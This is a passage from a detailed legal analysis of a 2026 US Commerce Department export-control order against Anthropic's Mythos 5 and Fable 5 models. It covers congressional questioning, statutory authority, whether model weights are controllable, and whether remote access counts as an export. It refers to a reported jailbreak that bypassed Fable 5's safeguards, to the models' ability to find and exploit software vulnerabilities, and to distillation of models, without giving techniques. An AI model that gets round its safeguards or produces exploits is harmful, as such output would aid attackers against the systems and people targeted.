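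The administration at first blamed the order on Anthropic's response to vulnerabilities. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who said the company's "recklessness" in addressing them had damaged the government's trust. Axios also reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. An anonymous article, *Suspending Fable 5 access*, says the administration had tried to get the company to pause the launch, but this is weak evidence, and Anthropic's two public statements don't mention such a request.

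Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. According to Freifeld, he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be true if he stated the legal conclusion without supporting facts, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

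Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a widely used commercial model over "a narrow potential jailbreak" (a way to get past the model's safeguards). It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new launch. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

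Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its deployment.

Anthropic and the unnamed person both had an interest in playing down the finding. But Anthropic named the models it had compared, so outsiders could try to repeat the test. The administration gave the public no technical evidence for its position.

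A serious argument still supports the administration's concern. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model, it relies on safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities. An official who learned that someone had bypassed them could reasonably worry about the next bypass, even if the first had exposed little. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so it doesn't show what a more determined attacker might have obtained.

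The government and the company also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The proposal does not specify who would decide the score if the developer and the government disagreed.

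The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. The earlier trouble over the South Korean partner may explain why, since it concerned who could use Mythos. If so, the department used one letter to address both weak safeguards on Fable, a public model, and doubts about the customers for Mythos, a restricted one.

### The House letter

Four members of the House of Representatives, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

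Several questions were about legal authority. The members asked Lutnick to confirm that he had relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and to name every other provision he had used. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies in section 4817 of ECRA and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

They also asked for the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use, the technical evaluations behind that finding, and the names of the agencies or contractors that took part. They asked whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The answer would show whether ECRA's caution about items that foreigners can easily get elsewhere applied to this order.

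The members also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether they had asked the company to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and how long they gave it to respond. The answers would help test the charge of recklessness, which would be much stronger if Anthropic had received the evidence and refused to act for several days than if officials had described the problem by telephone a few hours before the order.

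The members also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, by what criteria, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. They offered to hold a classified roundtable if necessary.

### Kessler's testimony

On 14 July, two weeks after the department lifted the order, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a hearing on BIS's budget. His prepared statement described the bureau's mission as safeguarding America's critical technology and supply chains (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Members pressed him on the Anthropic letter, which Lutnick had signed although it used a power that BIS normally exercises.

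S&P Global (2026) gives the fullest account of Kessler's answers. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. When BIS issues is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter.

This made the restriction easier to impose than to remove through the ordinary licensing process. Commerce could create the licence requirement alone, but three other departments would have had a role in reviewing any application from Anthropic. Reported calls from Bessent and Cairncross suggest that other officials were involved informally, but informal involvement does not require a department to examine the evidence or record its view.

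Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Jassy had warned the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own judgement of the risk of the model spreading.

When members asked whether BIS had carried out its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Commerce testing centre. He added that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models", but he did not describe any test of Fable 5 or say what the centre had found.

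This answer is harder to evaluate because Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly left an unacceptable risk. Both views could be right if even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable. But the account of the centre's opinion comes from Anthropic, which does not give the dates of the tests.

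Kessler's reason also differs from the one officials gave in June. A company's recklessness and a model's danger are separate grounds for action, though a developer that dismisses warnings may leave a dangerous weakness unfixed. Kessler's testimony did not make clear whether a cooperative attitude could have prevented the letter, which other developers would need to know to avoid a similar one.

In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Swift (2026) reports that he called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Asked whether the administration would establish public rules for the whole industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." For now, he pointed to President Trump's June executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before launch.

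Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler was telling developers that BIS might restrict their models if they declined to join. HSF Kramer had already asked how voluntary the review could be after the action against Anthropic.

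Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. BIS was seeking $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

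Bill Huizenga, another Republican, criticised the bureau for doing too little. He asked why it had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. When BIS took its unprecedented step against an American developer, it had added no company to the Entity List, its main list of foreign companies, since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited by S&P Global.

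### Does section 744.22(b) fit the order?

For legal authority, Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which authorizes is-informed letters, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Under section 744.22(b), BIS may inform a person that they need a licence for specific exports, reexports or in-country transfers of any item subject to the EAR. BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the item to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Diversion means sending an item to someone other than its declared recipient or using it for an undeclared purpose.

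The table shows how this condition would apply to five hypothetical users if the models are subject to the EAR and access to them is an export. Both assumptions are disputed.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence under the order? | Is there a military-intelligence link to a listed country? |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian military intelligence officer in Moscow | Yes | Yes |
| A trading firm in Dubai that secretly buys access for the officer | Yes | Yes, through diversion |
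| A hospital in Lyon that uses Fable 5 to plan shifts | Yes | No sign of one |
| A Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco | Yes | No sign of one |
| An American in Ohio who secretly passes answers to the officer | No | Yes, through diversion |

The order and the regulation match in the first two cases. In the next two, the order covered people who show no sign of the danger the regulation addresses. The American in Ohio presents that danger, but the order did not restrict his access.

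The department can defend the order's wide scope by pointing to the word "risk", since BIS does not have to prove that a customer works for Russian military intelligence. An intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name. It could use a front company in a friendly country or hire someone whose nationality would not raise suspicion. BIS widened its chip controls in 2023 for the same reason, but did so in a published rule.

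Anthropic's explanation for the shutdown supports the department's position here. If the company could not tell a Canadian user from a Russian one in real time, an order covering only Russians might also have forced it to disable Fable 5 for everyone, or been easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis in the public record for worrying about foreign military intelligence services.

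This defence is much weaker for people whose identity Anthropic already knew, such as its own employees, than for anonymous members of the public. The order of 12 June covered employees too, and Lutnick exempted them two weeks later. He may have learned something reassuring in the meantime, but the department could have left them out from the start or explained why they posed a risk.

Another difficulty is that the regulation refers to "specific" exports, reexports and transfers, while the letter covered all of them for the two products, to every country and every foreign person. Earlier letters on chips and chipmaking equipment had required licences for dealings with particular customers. The department could argue that this letter was specific because it named one exporter and two products. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using military-intelligence grounds to support a worldwide requirement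 regardless of end use. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The outcome of the dispute also fits the regulation imperfectly. The list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 was a sensible response to a diversion risk, because it limited who could use the model, and Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated such risks. For Fable 5, the main technical change was a classifier that blocks a type of request from all users. This protects against military intelligence services too, but it is the remedy one would choose for a general cybersecurity problem, and none of the three published commitments requires Anthropic to identify users from the listed countries.

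On the public record, section 744.22(b) gives good support for a letter covering the listed countries and suspected intermediaries elsewhere. It could support a wider order if the department showed that Anthropic had no practical way to separate risky users from safe ones. Lutnick's letter did not show this, although ECRA's "only to the extent necessary" standard called for it. The clearest sign that he went further than the military-intelligence risk required is that he included Anthropic's own staff.

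## Whether an AI model is an item the law can control

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS restrict only items subject to the EAR, and an item must be a commodity, software or technology. Lutnick listed the restricted items as "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". If he meant the models themselves rather than their weights or source code, this was the first time the department had treated a model as controlled technology, according to a Mayer Brown article on Mondaq (2026).

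"The model" could mean the file of weights, the working system that customers use, or the answers the system gives. The weights fit the legal definitions best, but not fully, and the department has not resolved the mismatch.

### Weights, working systems and answers

ECRA defines technology as information, whether or not it has a physical form, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, which may be a commodity, software or technology. Information that does not meet this definition is outside the EAR, however dangerous it may be. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out.

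A model's weights are stored in a distinct file, which an employee could copy to a drive and take out of the country. The file contains numbers rather than instructions, so it is easier to describe as information than as software. The program that loads the numbers and calculates with them is software. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in the Harvard Law Review, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

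But information counts as technology only if it helps someone develop, produce or use something else. A drawing of a turbine blade is technology because a factory needs it to make the blade. For a model's weights, the department could point to several such items:

- The program that runs the model is useless without the weights, so they are necessary for its use. This argument works for almost any model, including one that only plays chess, and for that reason it gives BIS no ground for restricting one model more than another.
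- A rival developer could use the weights to build another AI model by training them further.
- The weights could help someone make a weapon or a hacking tool. The Commerce Control List already has an entry for technology to develop "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run commands.

The hacking tool classification comes closest to what officials feared, but it is also the hardest to prove. Mayer Brown points out that the EAR use the word "required" where the statute has "necessary". For listed technology, BIS limits "required" to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance or function. Suppose a hospital uses a model to plan shifts and a criminal uses the same model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). The department could argue that the weights make the exploit possible. A developer could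 answer that a general-purpose file is not peculiarly responsible for any one of its thousands of uses. The intrusion software entry also exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, which are much of what Anthropic's partners wanted Mythos for.

Lutnick did not say which item the two models were necessary or required for. Section 744.22(b) also covers items that are not on the Control List, so he did not have to show that the models matched an entry on it. The models still had to be some kind of technology or software.

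The working system is a worse fit because it consists of weights, code, servers and safeguards, which belong to different legal categories. Lutnick first lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for selected partners, and lifted it on Fable 5 only after Anthropic had added a classifier. If the weights were the controlled item, the department would have had little reason to treat the two differently, since they share an underlying model, and the new classifier would not have changed the item. In practice, Lutnick was controlling what users could get the system to do. That is a sensible way to think about risk, but the EAR have no category for capabilities.

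The department could classify the whole system as software, but part of its order would then no longer apply, because a foreign national in the United States who only runs object code does not receive a deemed export. The EAR's list of forms that technology can take includes "models", but this gives the department little help because, according to Mayer Brown, the wording dates back to at least 1996, long before commercial language models existed.

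Rozenshtein has also suggested that a model's individual answers may count as "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. Detailed instructions for making a missile part might qualify, but a shift plan for a hospital in Lyon would not. This theory would support restrictions on particular answers, although Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or the items they might help someone build.

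### How BIS listed model weights in 2025

BIS had already made model weights a controlled item in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set country limits on chips. The rule created classification 4E091 for the weights. The "4" is the Control List's category for computers, and the "E" is its group for technology, as opposed to "D" for software.

The entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer can count training operations without judging how dangerous the model is, so the test was fairly easy to apply. It was also crude, because it could miss a smaller model trained specially for hacking and cover a larger one that was harmless. BIS intended the threshold to be adjustable, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a database entry that reproduces the regulatory text.

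BIS limited the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so weights that anyone could download were exempt. The EAR's exclusion for published information would have exempted most of them anyway.

BIS said it needed the new controls to protect national security and foreign policy interests, and that it wanted AI to spread through secure channels. In its guidance to cloud companies, it warned that because weights are digital, a customer who trained a model on rented computers could easily send the result to a restricted destination. A cloud company helping a customer from outside the favoured allied countries train a covered model was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

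Companies based in those allied countries could receive covered weights without an individual licence. They could also store the weights in a third country, as long as that country was not Macau or under an American arms embargo and the storage site met certain security standards. Everyone else needed a licence.

The rule also covered models that no American had trained. Weights produced abroad on controlled American chips were subject to the EAR, even if someone later fine-tuned them (trained them further) or quantised them (stored the numbers less precisely to save space). A laboratory in São Paulo that trained a closed model above the threshold on H100s would have needed an American licence to send its own weights to Lisbon. BIS borrowed this part from its rules on foreign factories, in effect treating the data centre as a factory and the weights as its product.

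### Repealed in 2026, not in 2025

Harvard Law Review says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, and concludes that the department was unlikely to have used a list entry for its June 2026 order. BIS encouraged the view that the rule was rescinded when it "announced a rescission" on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). But an agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release, and in the PDF version of the same release BIS said only that it had "initiated" a rescission.

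The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. The department had told GAO that the press release only began the process of rescinding the rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of the diffusion rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

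The GAO also decided that the refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because the limitation period for ECRA violations is five years. A company that had relied on the government's public promise not to enforce the rule would have had a strong defense, though not a certain one.

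The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect. Holland & Knight reports that the rule removed classification 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad, and WilmerHale also describes it as the formal rescission.

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the largest closed models was still law. He could have invoked it if the Claude models passed the threshold, but he would have been enforcing against one company a rule that his department had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule also covered only the weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

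Since the repeal, the Control List has had no entry specifically for model weights. Unless another entry describes them, they are EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the export rules but not on the list. A developer could send a frontier model's weights to an ordinary business in Germany without a licence. It would need a licence for a Chinese customer only if the customer's identity or planned use required one, or if BIS had demanded one by letter.

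### Section 4817 step by step

Lutnick's other authority was section 4817 of ECRA, which Congress wrote for technologies that the existing lists had missed. It calls them "emerging and foundational technologies" but defines neither word. U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out the procedure:

1. The President establishes and leads a continuing process with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and with other agencies where appropriate.
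2. The agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain older controls do not already cover. They use public and classified information, findings from reviews of foreign investment, and advice from the Commerce Department's advisory committees.
3. They consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad.
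4. The process must include a period of public notice and comment.
5. The Commerce Secretary imposes controls on the technology the agencies have identified. He may set the level of control in coordination with Defense, State and other departments, but with limited exceptions he must at least require a licence for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo.
6. The Secretary of State proposes the same control to the relevant international export control groups. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether to continue alone.

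The Commerce Secretary must also report on the results to Congress, and to the committee that reviews foreign investment, at least every 180 days.

In the fifth step, Congress allowed "interim controls" and gave the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter. This is the statute's best support for what Lutnick did, because it shows that Congress expected the Secretary to act by letter before publishing a regulation.

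However, the power applies to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning technology that has gone through the earlier steps. The department has not published any finding that identifies frontier models, or these two models, under that subsection. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review.

The department could answer that the agencies identified AI long ago, since BIS asked for public comment in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. But asking for comment on a whole field is much weaker than finding that a particular technology is essential to national security. The department's better argument is that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for months of public comment. The statute requires the process to "include" a comment period but does not expressly require that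 period to end before an interim control begins.

That argument might excuse skipping the comment period but not the identification, because the agencies could identify a technology in a classified meeting within days. On the most natural reading, Commerce may send a letter before it issues the regulation, and perhaps before the public comments, but only after other departments have taken part in deciding that the technology qualifies.

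The unrepealed diffusion rule caused a further problem in June. Section 4817 leaves items on the Control List for reasons of regional stability to older controls, and BIS had put its licence requirement for weights in its regional stability rules. If the weights of Fable and Mythos passed the threshold, they were arguably outside section 4817 until November. The department could avoid this problem by saying that it had restricted the models and not their weights, but models fit the definition of technology less well than weights do.

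Under section 4817, the Secretary does not have to require a licence for the sale of a finished item that an American company generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 was such a product, if a model is an item at all, but he could still choose to restrict it. He may not, however, use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" from sanctions. For controls imposed under section 4817, Harvard Law Review is therefore not quite right to treat this protection as a limit that the EAR lack. Whether a model counts as informational material is part of the free-speech dispute.

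### A temporary listing in place of a letter

BIS could have acted quickly and in public by using the EAR's 0Y521 series. This is a holding category for items that BIS wants to control while it decides whether they need a permanent entry or belong in EAR99. The "Y" is replaced by a letter for the kind of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. To use the category for a model, BIS would have to say whether the model was software or technology.

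Under section 742.6(a)(8) of the EAR, the Commerce Department can put an item in the series only if the Defense and State Departments agree. The classification lasts one year, but BIS can extend it. BIS used the series for AI in January 2020, when it classified certain software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images under 0D521.

Unlike the June letter, a temporary listing would bind every exporter, not just one, describe the item publicly, and require the consent of departments that had no formal part in the order to Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use such a listing once it has identified the technical features that concern it, so that all developers know where the threshold lies.

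The difficult part would be describing which models are controlled. A control on the weights of any model "that can find software vulnerabilities" would cover many models already on sale. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. The government could restrict only models that give an adversary something other available models do not, or it could restrict every model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, an argument that depends on the narrower approach.

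Hoefer takes the broader approach seriously because no government can take back a capability once it has spread. The broader approach is also easier to administer, since officials would not have to track what every other model in the world can do. But section 4817 requires the agencies to consider foreign development of a technology, and ECRA's policy statement expresses doubt about the value of unilateral controls on items that foreigners can easily get elsewhere. Congress therefore seems to have wanted officials to compare a model with what is available abroad, even though this is more work.

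A temporary listing would settle what the controlled item was, but BIS would still have to show that a customer who sends a prompt to the item receives an export of it.

### Published information

None of these powers cover published information or software. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include public libraries, open conferences, websites anyone can visit, and subscriptions open to any individual who wants to buy the information.

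| Case | What can the public obtain? | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer posts weights for anyone to download and share | The weights | Yes |
| A developer gives weights to approved researchers who must not pass them on | Nothing | No |
| A company downloads open weights, trains them further and keeps the result private | The original weights | Only to the original weights |
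| Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 | Answers | Not to the weights or the code |
| Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 | Nothing | No |

Open weights are not subject to the EAR if the developer lets people pass them on freely, so BIS cannot control them even with an is-informed letter. Some developers attach conditions to the licence. A ban on using the model for fraud arguably doesn't restrict the weights' dissemination. A ban on sharing copies probably would, and the weights would then lose their exclusion from the EAR.

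It is less clear whether the EAR still covers a closed model's weights after a thief posts them on a public website. The test in section 734.7 is whether the technology "has been made available to the public", and it does not expressly require the owner's consent. The thief may have broken the law by sending the file abroad, but someone who downloads it afterwards could argue that it is no longer subject to the EAR.

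The exclusion is awkward as policy because BIS can control weights that a developer keeps secret but not equally capable weights that a developer publishes for anyone to use. BIS has already made exceptions that keep some published encryption software subject to the EAR, along with files posted online that a machine can use directly to make certain firearms or their frames or receivers. It could write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, though it would face free-speech objections.

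Anthropic had sold the use of Fable very widely without publishing the model, because subscribers receive only its answers, whereas a newspaper's subscribers receive the newspaper itself. The exclusion does not depend on the number of users. Harvard Law Review nevertheless thinks it gives Anthropic "a plausible out" for a paid service with hundreds of millions of users, because the journal describes section 734.7 as excepting software that has been widely disseminated.

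Anthropic could still use the department's own theory against it. If giving a customer access to Fable released the model, as Lutnick assumed, then Anthropic had released it to almost anyone who wanted to subscribe, which sounds much like the EAR's example of publishing by subscription. If customers received only answers, Anthropic had neither published the model nor released it to foreigners.

The department can partly avoid this problem because release and publication have different tests. A company that shows its source code to a thousand foreign customers under confidentiality agreements has released the code without publishing it. Likewise, a service is not available without restriction if it refuses customers in some countries or limits what customers may do with its answers. Section 734.7 is therefore a weak defence for a closed model. Anthropic's stronger argument is that the EAR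 defines release narrowly.

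## Whether giving access to a model is an export

When a user in Paris sends a question to an AI model in a Virginia data centre, an answer comes back and the model stays in Virginia. The June order to Anthropic treated this as an export of the model. The department has not published its legal reasoning, but the argument needs three premises:

1. The model is technology or software that BIS can control.
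2. A user who sends prompts receives that technology or software, because the developer either transmits it or releases it to the user.
3. If the user is abroad, this is an export. If the user is a foreign person in the United States, it is a deemed export.

The law has no clear category for a model, so it is doubtful whether BIS can control one at all. If it can, showing that a foreign user's receipt of the model is an export would be fairly easy, because section 4801 of ECRA defines "export" to include sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. It would be harder to show that a user who only reads the model's answers has received the model.

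The department needs both transmission and release to justify the whole order. When a Canadian engineer uses the model in San Francisco, nothing crosses a border, so the department would have to show a release. An American on holiday in Paris is not a foreign person, so the department would have to show that Anthropic had transmitted the model to France.

### What the user receives

A release happens when a foreign person sees or learns controlled technology or source code. When BIS wrote this definition in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Harvard Law Review recounts that BIS also said "potential access" is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

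Suppose a foreign technician services the air conditioning in a room where a computer stores secret chip designs. He might be able to get into the computer, but there is no release unless he actually sees the designs. Someone who chats with Claude is further from the weights than the technician is from the designs, because Anthropic secures the weights and the chat window offers no way to open them. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such a chat as a release.

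A chat user learns almost nothing about how to build or run the model, just as a passenger who has flown a hundred times knows what an aircraft can do but could not build one. This would weaken a reply from the department that people learn about a machine by using it, and that BIS's definition covers "other inspection" as well as visual inspection.

Another possible argument relies on the rule that sharing a password can need the same permission as sharing the technology it protects. A login for Claude is a password, but it lets the customer use the model without seeing its weights or code. This argument therefore also depends on whether using a model counts as a release.

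Transmission is no easier to show, because the only thing that travels from Virginia to Paris is the answer.

Calling the model "software" weakens the department's position. The deemed-export rule, which applies to foreign nationals inside the United States, covers source code but not object code, and a chat user receives neither. BIS has also said in writing that software running on an American server is not exported when people abroad use it.

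### BIS's opinions on cloud services

BIS took that position in a series of advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. In October 2008, a cloud computing provider asked whether it was exporting anything when customers ran programs or stored data on its machines. BIS (2009) answered the following January that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

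The provider also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality. BIS said no, because the service was not subject to the rules. The June order made nationality decisive for a similar business.

In the same 2009 letter, BIS said that a provider does export something if it sends the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals for using the service. BIS also warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. A chatbot differs from the service in the letter, whose provider rented out machines and could not see what customers ran on them, because Anthropic supplies the model itself and screens the requests.

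BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns a service much closer to a chatbot. A company asked about online shops where customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS decided that this involved no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It found no basis for requiring a licence even though the software included encryption programs on the Commerce Control List and the users included foreign governments outside a list of favoured countries.

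If a foreign ministry can use listed encryption software on an American server without a licence, a hospital in Lyon presumably should not need one to use Fable 5. However, BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining what it meant. It may have meant manuals like those in the 2009 letter, or results that contain technical information. In either case, the program on the server has not been exported.

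The 2011 opinion is about a cloud company whose foreign staff could see controlled data that customers had stored. BIS said the company was not making deemed exports, because it was not the exporter of the customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objects that a person can make a deemed export without being an ordinary exporter, which is why the law has a separate term for it. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) notes that the opinion seems to leave the customer responsible for what the cloud company's foreign staff see. Even if BIS was right, the opinion would not help an AI developer whose foreign employees handle the developer's own weights.

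These letters are not regulations, and BIS wrote each for one set of facts, but companies relied on them to build a large industry. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says the 2014 opinion let online software companies grow quickly without treating each customer interaction as a potential export. A Mayer Brown article on Mondaq notes that BIS still had all three opinions on its website after the order to Anthropic.

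BIS has also restricted remote use without calling it an export. One licence exception for computers long carried a condition barring nationals of countries such as Iran and North Korea from using the machines, even remotely. In the 2009 letter, BIS said the condition still applied to a computer sent abroad under that exception, but not where a cloud mixed so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

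The November 2026 rule on data centres works in a similar way, because the licence requirement attaches to chips that have gone abroad. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. If giving access to a model were already an export, BIS would have had much less need to base the requirement on chips. But this is only indirect evidence of what BIS thinks, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

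### Distillation

The simplest argument for treating access as an export is that remote use gives people what they want from the software. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observes that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if he had installed it at home. Likewise, a foreign intelligence officer looking for a way into a power company's network could get the same help from a model on an American server as from his own copy. BIS rejected this reasoning for software in 2014. Remote access also differs from export in its security risk, because a developer can cut off a user's access but cannot take back a copied file.

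Distillation gives the department a better argument for treating access as an export, because it lets someone who can only use a model make something like a copy of it. A rival developer sends the model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, although the rival never sees the original's weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have taken abilities from its models this way, so it would have difficulty denying the risk.

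Fear of distillation may have partly motivated the order. Hoefer mentions a report that officials worried that a China-linked group that had used Mythos might distil it. The report rests on one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. That worry would fit Under Secretary Kessler's later testimony that the government acted because of the risk that the model would spread.

As a legal theory, though, the idea that access is a release because users might distill the model is hard to reconcile with BIS's treatment of object code. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review argues that if the chance of laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a release, the chance of distillation shouldn't turn access into one.

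The department could answer that large-scale distillation is no longer just a possibility once a customer is doing it. Suppose a company shows a visitor a secret drawing one square inch at a time. By the end he has seen the whole drawing, and the company could not reasonably argue that each piece was too small to count. A million answers from a model might add up in the same way.

But unlike the pieces of the drawing, the answers do not together make up the original, which here is the model's weights. They are material for training a different model, which has different weights. To call this a release of the original model, the department would have to treat the model's ability as the thing it controls, and the EAR have no category for abilities.

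Even if a court accepted the theory, it would not justify the June order, because a person who asks for help with a tax form is not copying anything. The theory might support a licence requirement for customers who send prompts in bulk, or for a company known to be training a rival model.

### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. He thinks it is "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The department could make more use of his suggestion that some answers, such as those that help someone develop or use software for cyberattacks, are themselves controlled technology.

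This avoids the problem with release, because the user receives the answer. BIS's definition of release covers written exchanges of technology with a foreign person, and a developer that sends a user in Paris an answer containing technology has also sent that technology out of the country.

The theory is strongest when the model's output is a program. If Mythos writes a working exploit for a foreign user, that user has received source code, which the deemed-export rule expressly names, so there is no need to decide whether a file of weights counts as technology.

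It could also cover a lot of ordinary work. Unpublished information about how to make a commercial product can be technology subject to the EAR even if it is not on the Control List. Exporting it usually needs no licence, but BIS can require one by letter. The same rules apply when an American engineer emails unpublished production advice to a client in Germany. But much of what a chatbot tells people is already public, and published information is not subject to the EAR.

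Lutnick did not use this theory in his letter. Mayer Brown suggests in the Mondaq article that the department may have been trying to address the models' offensive outputs rather than claim power over AI models in general.

To justify banning all access because some answers are dangerous, the department would need to show that it had no narrower way to stop those answers. Rozenshtein says a blanket ban would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were so weak that any foreign user might obtain controlled information. The two sides disagreed about how weak the safeguards were. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the reported bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

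The argument for a preventive ban is reasonable if the safeguards really did fail, since a developer can't inspect an answer before the model writes it. But Harvard Law Review points out that a future answer is only something a user might obtain, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Similarly, an engineering firm does not need a licence for every call with a foreign client because an engineer might disclose controlled technology.

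### Power over services

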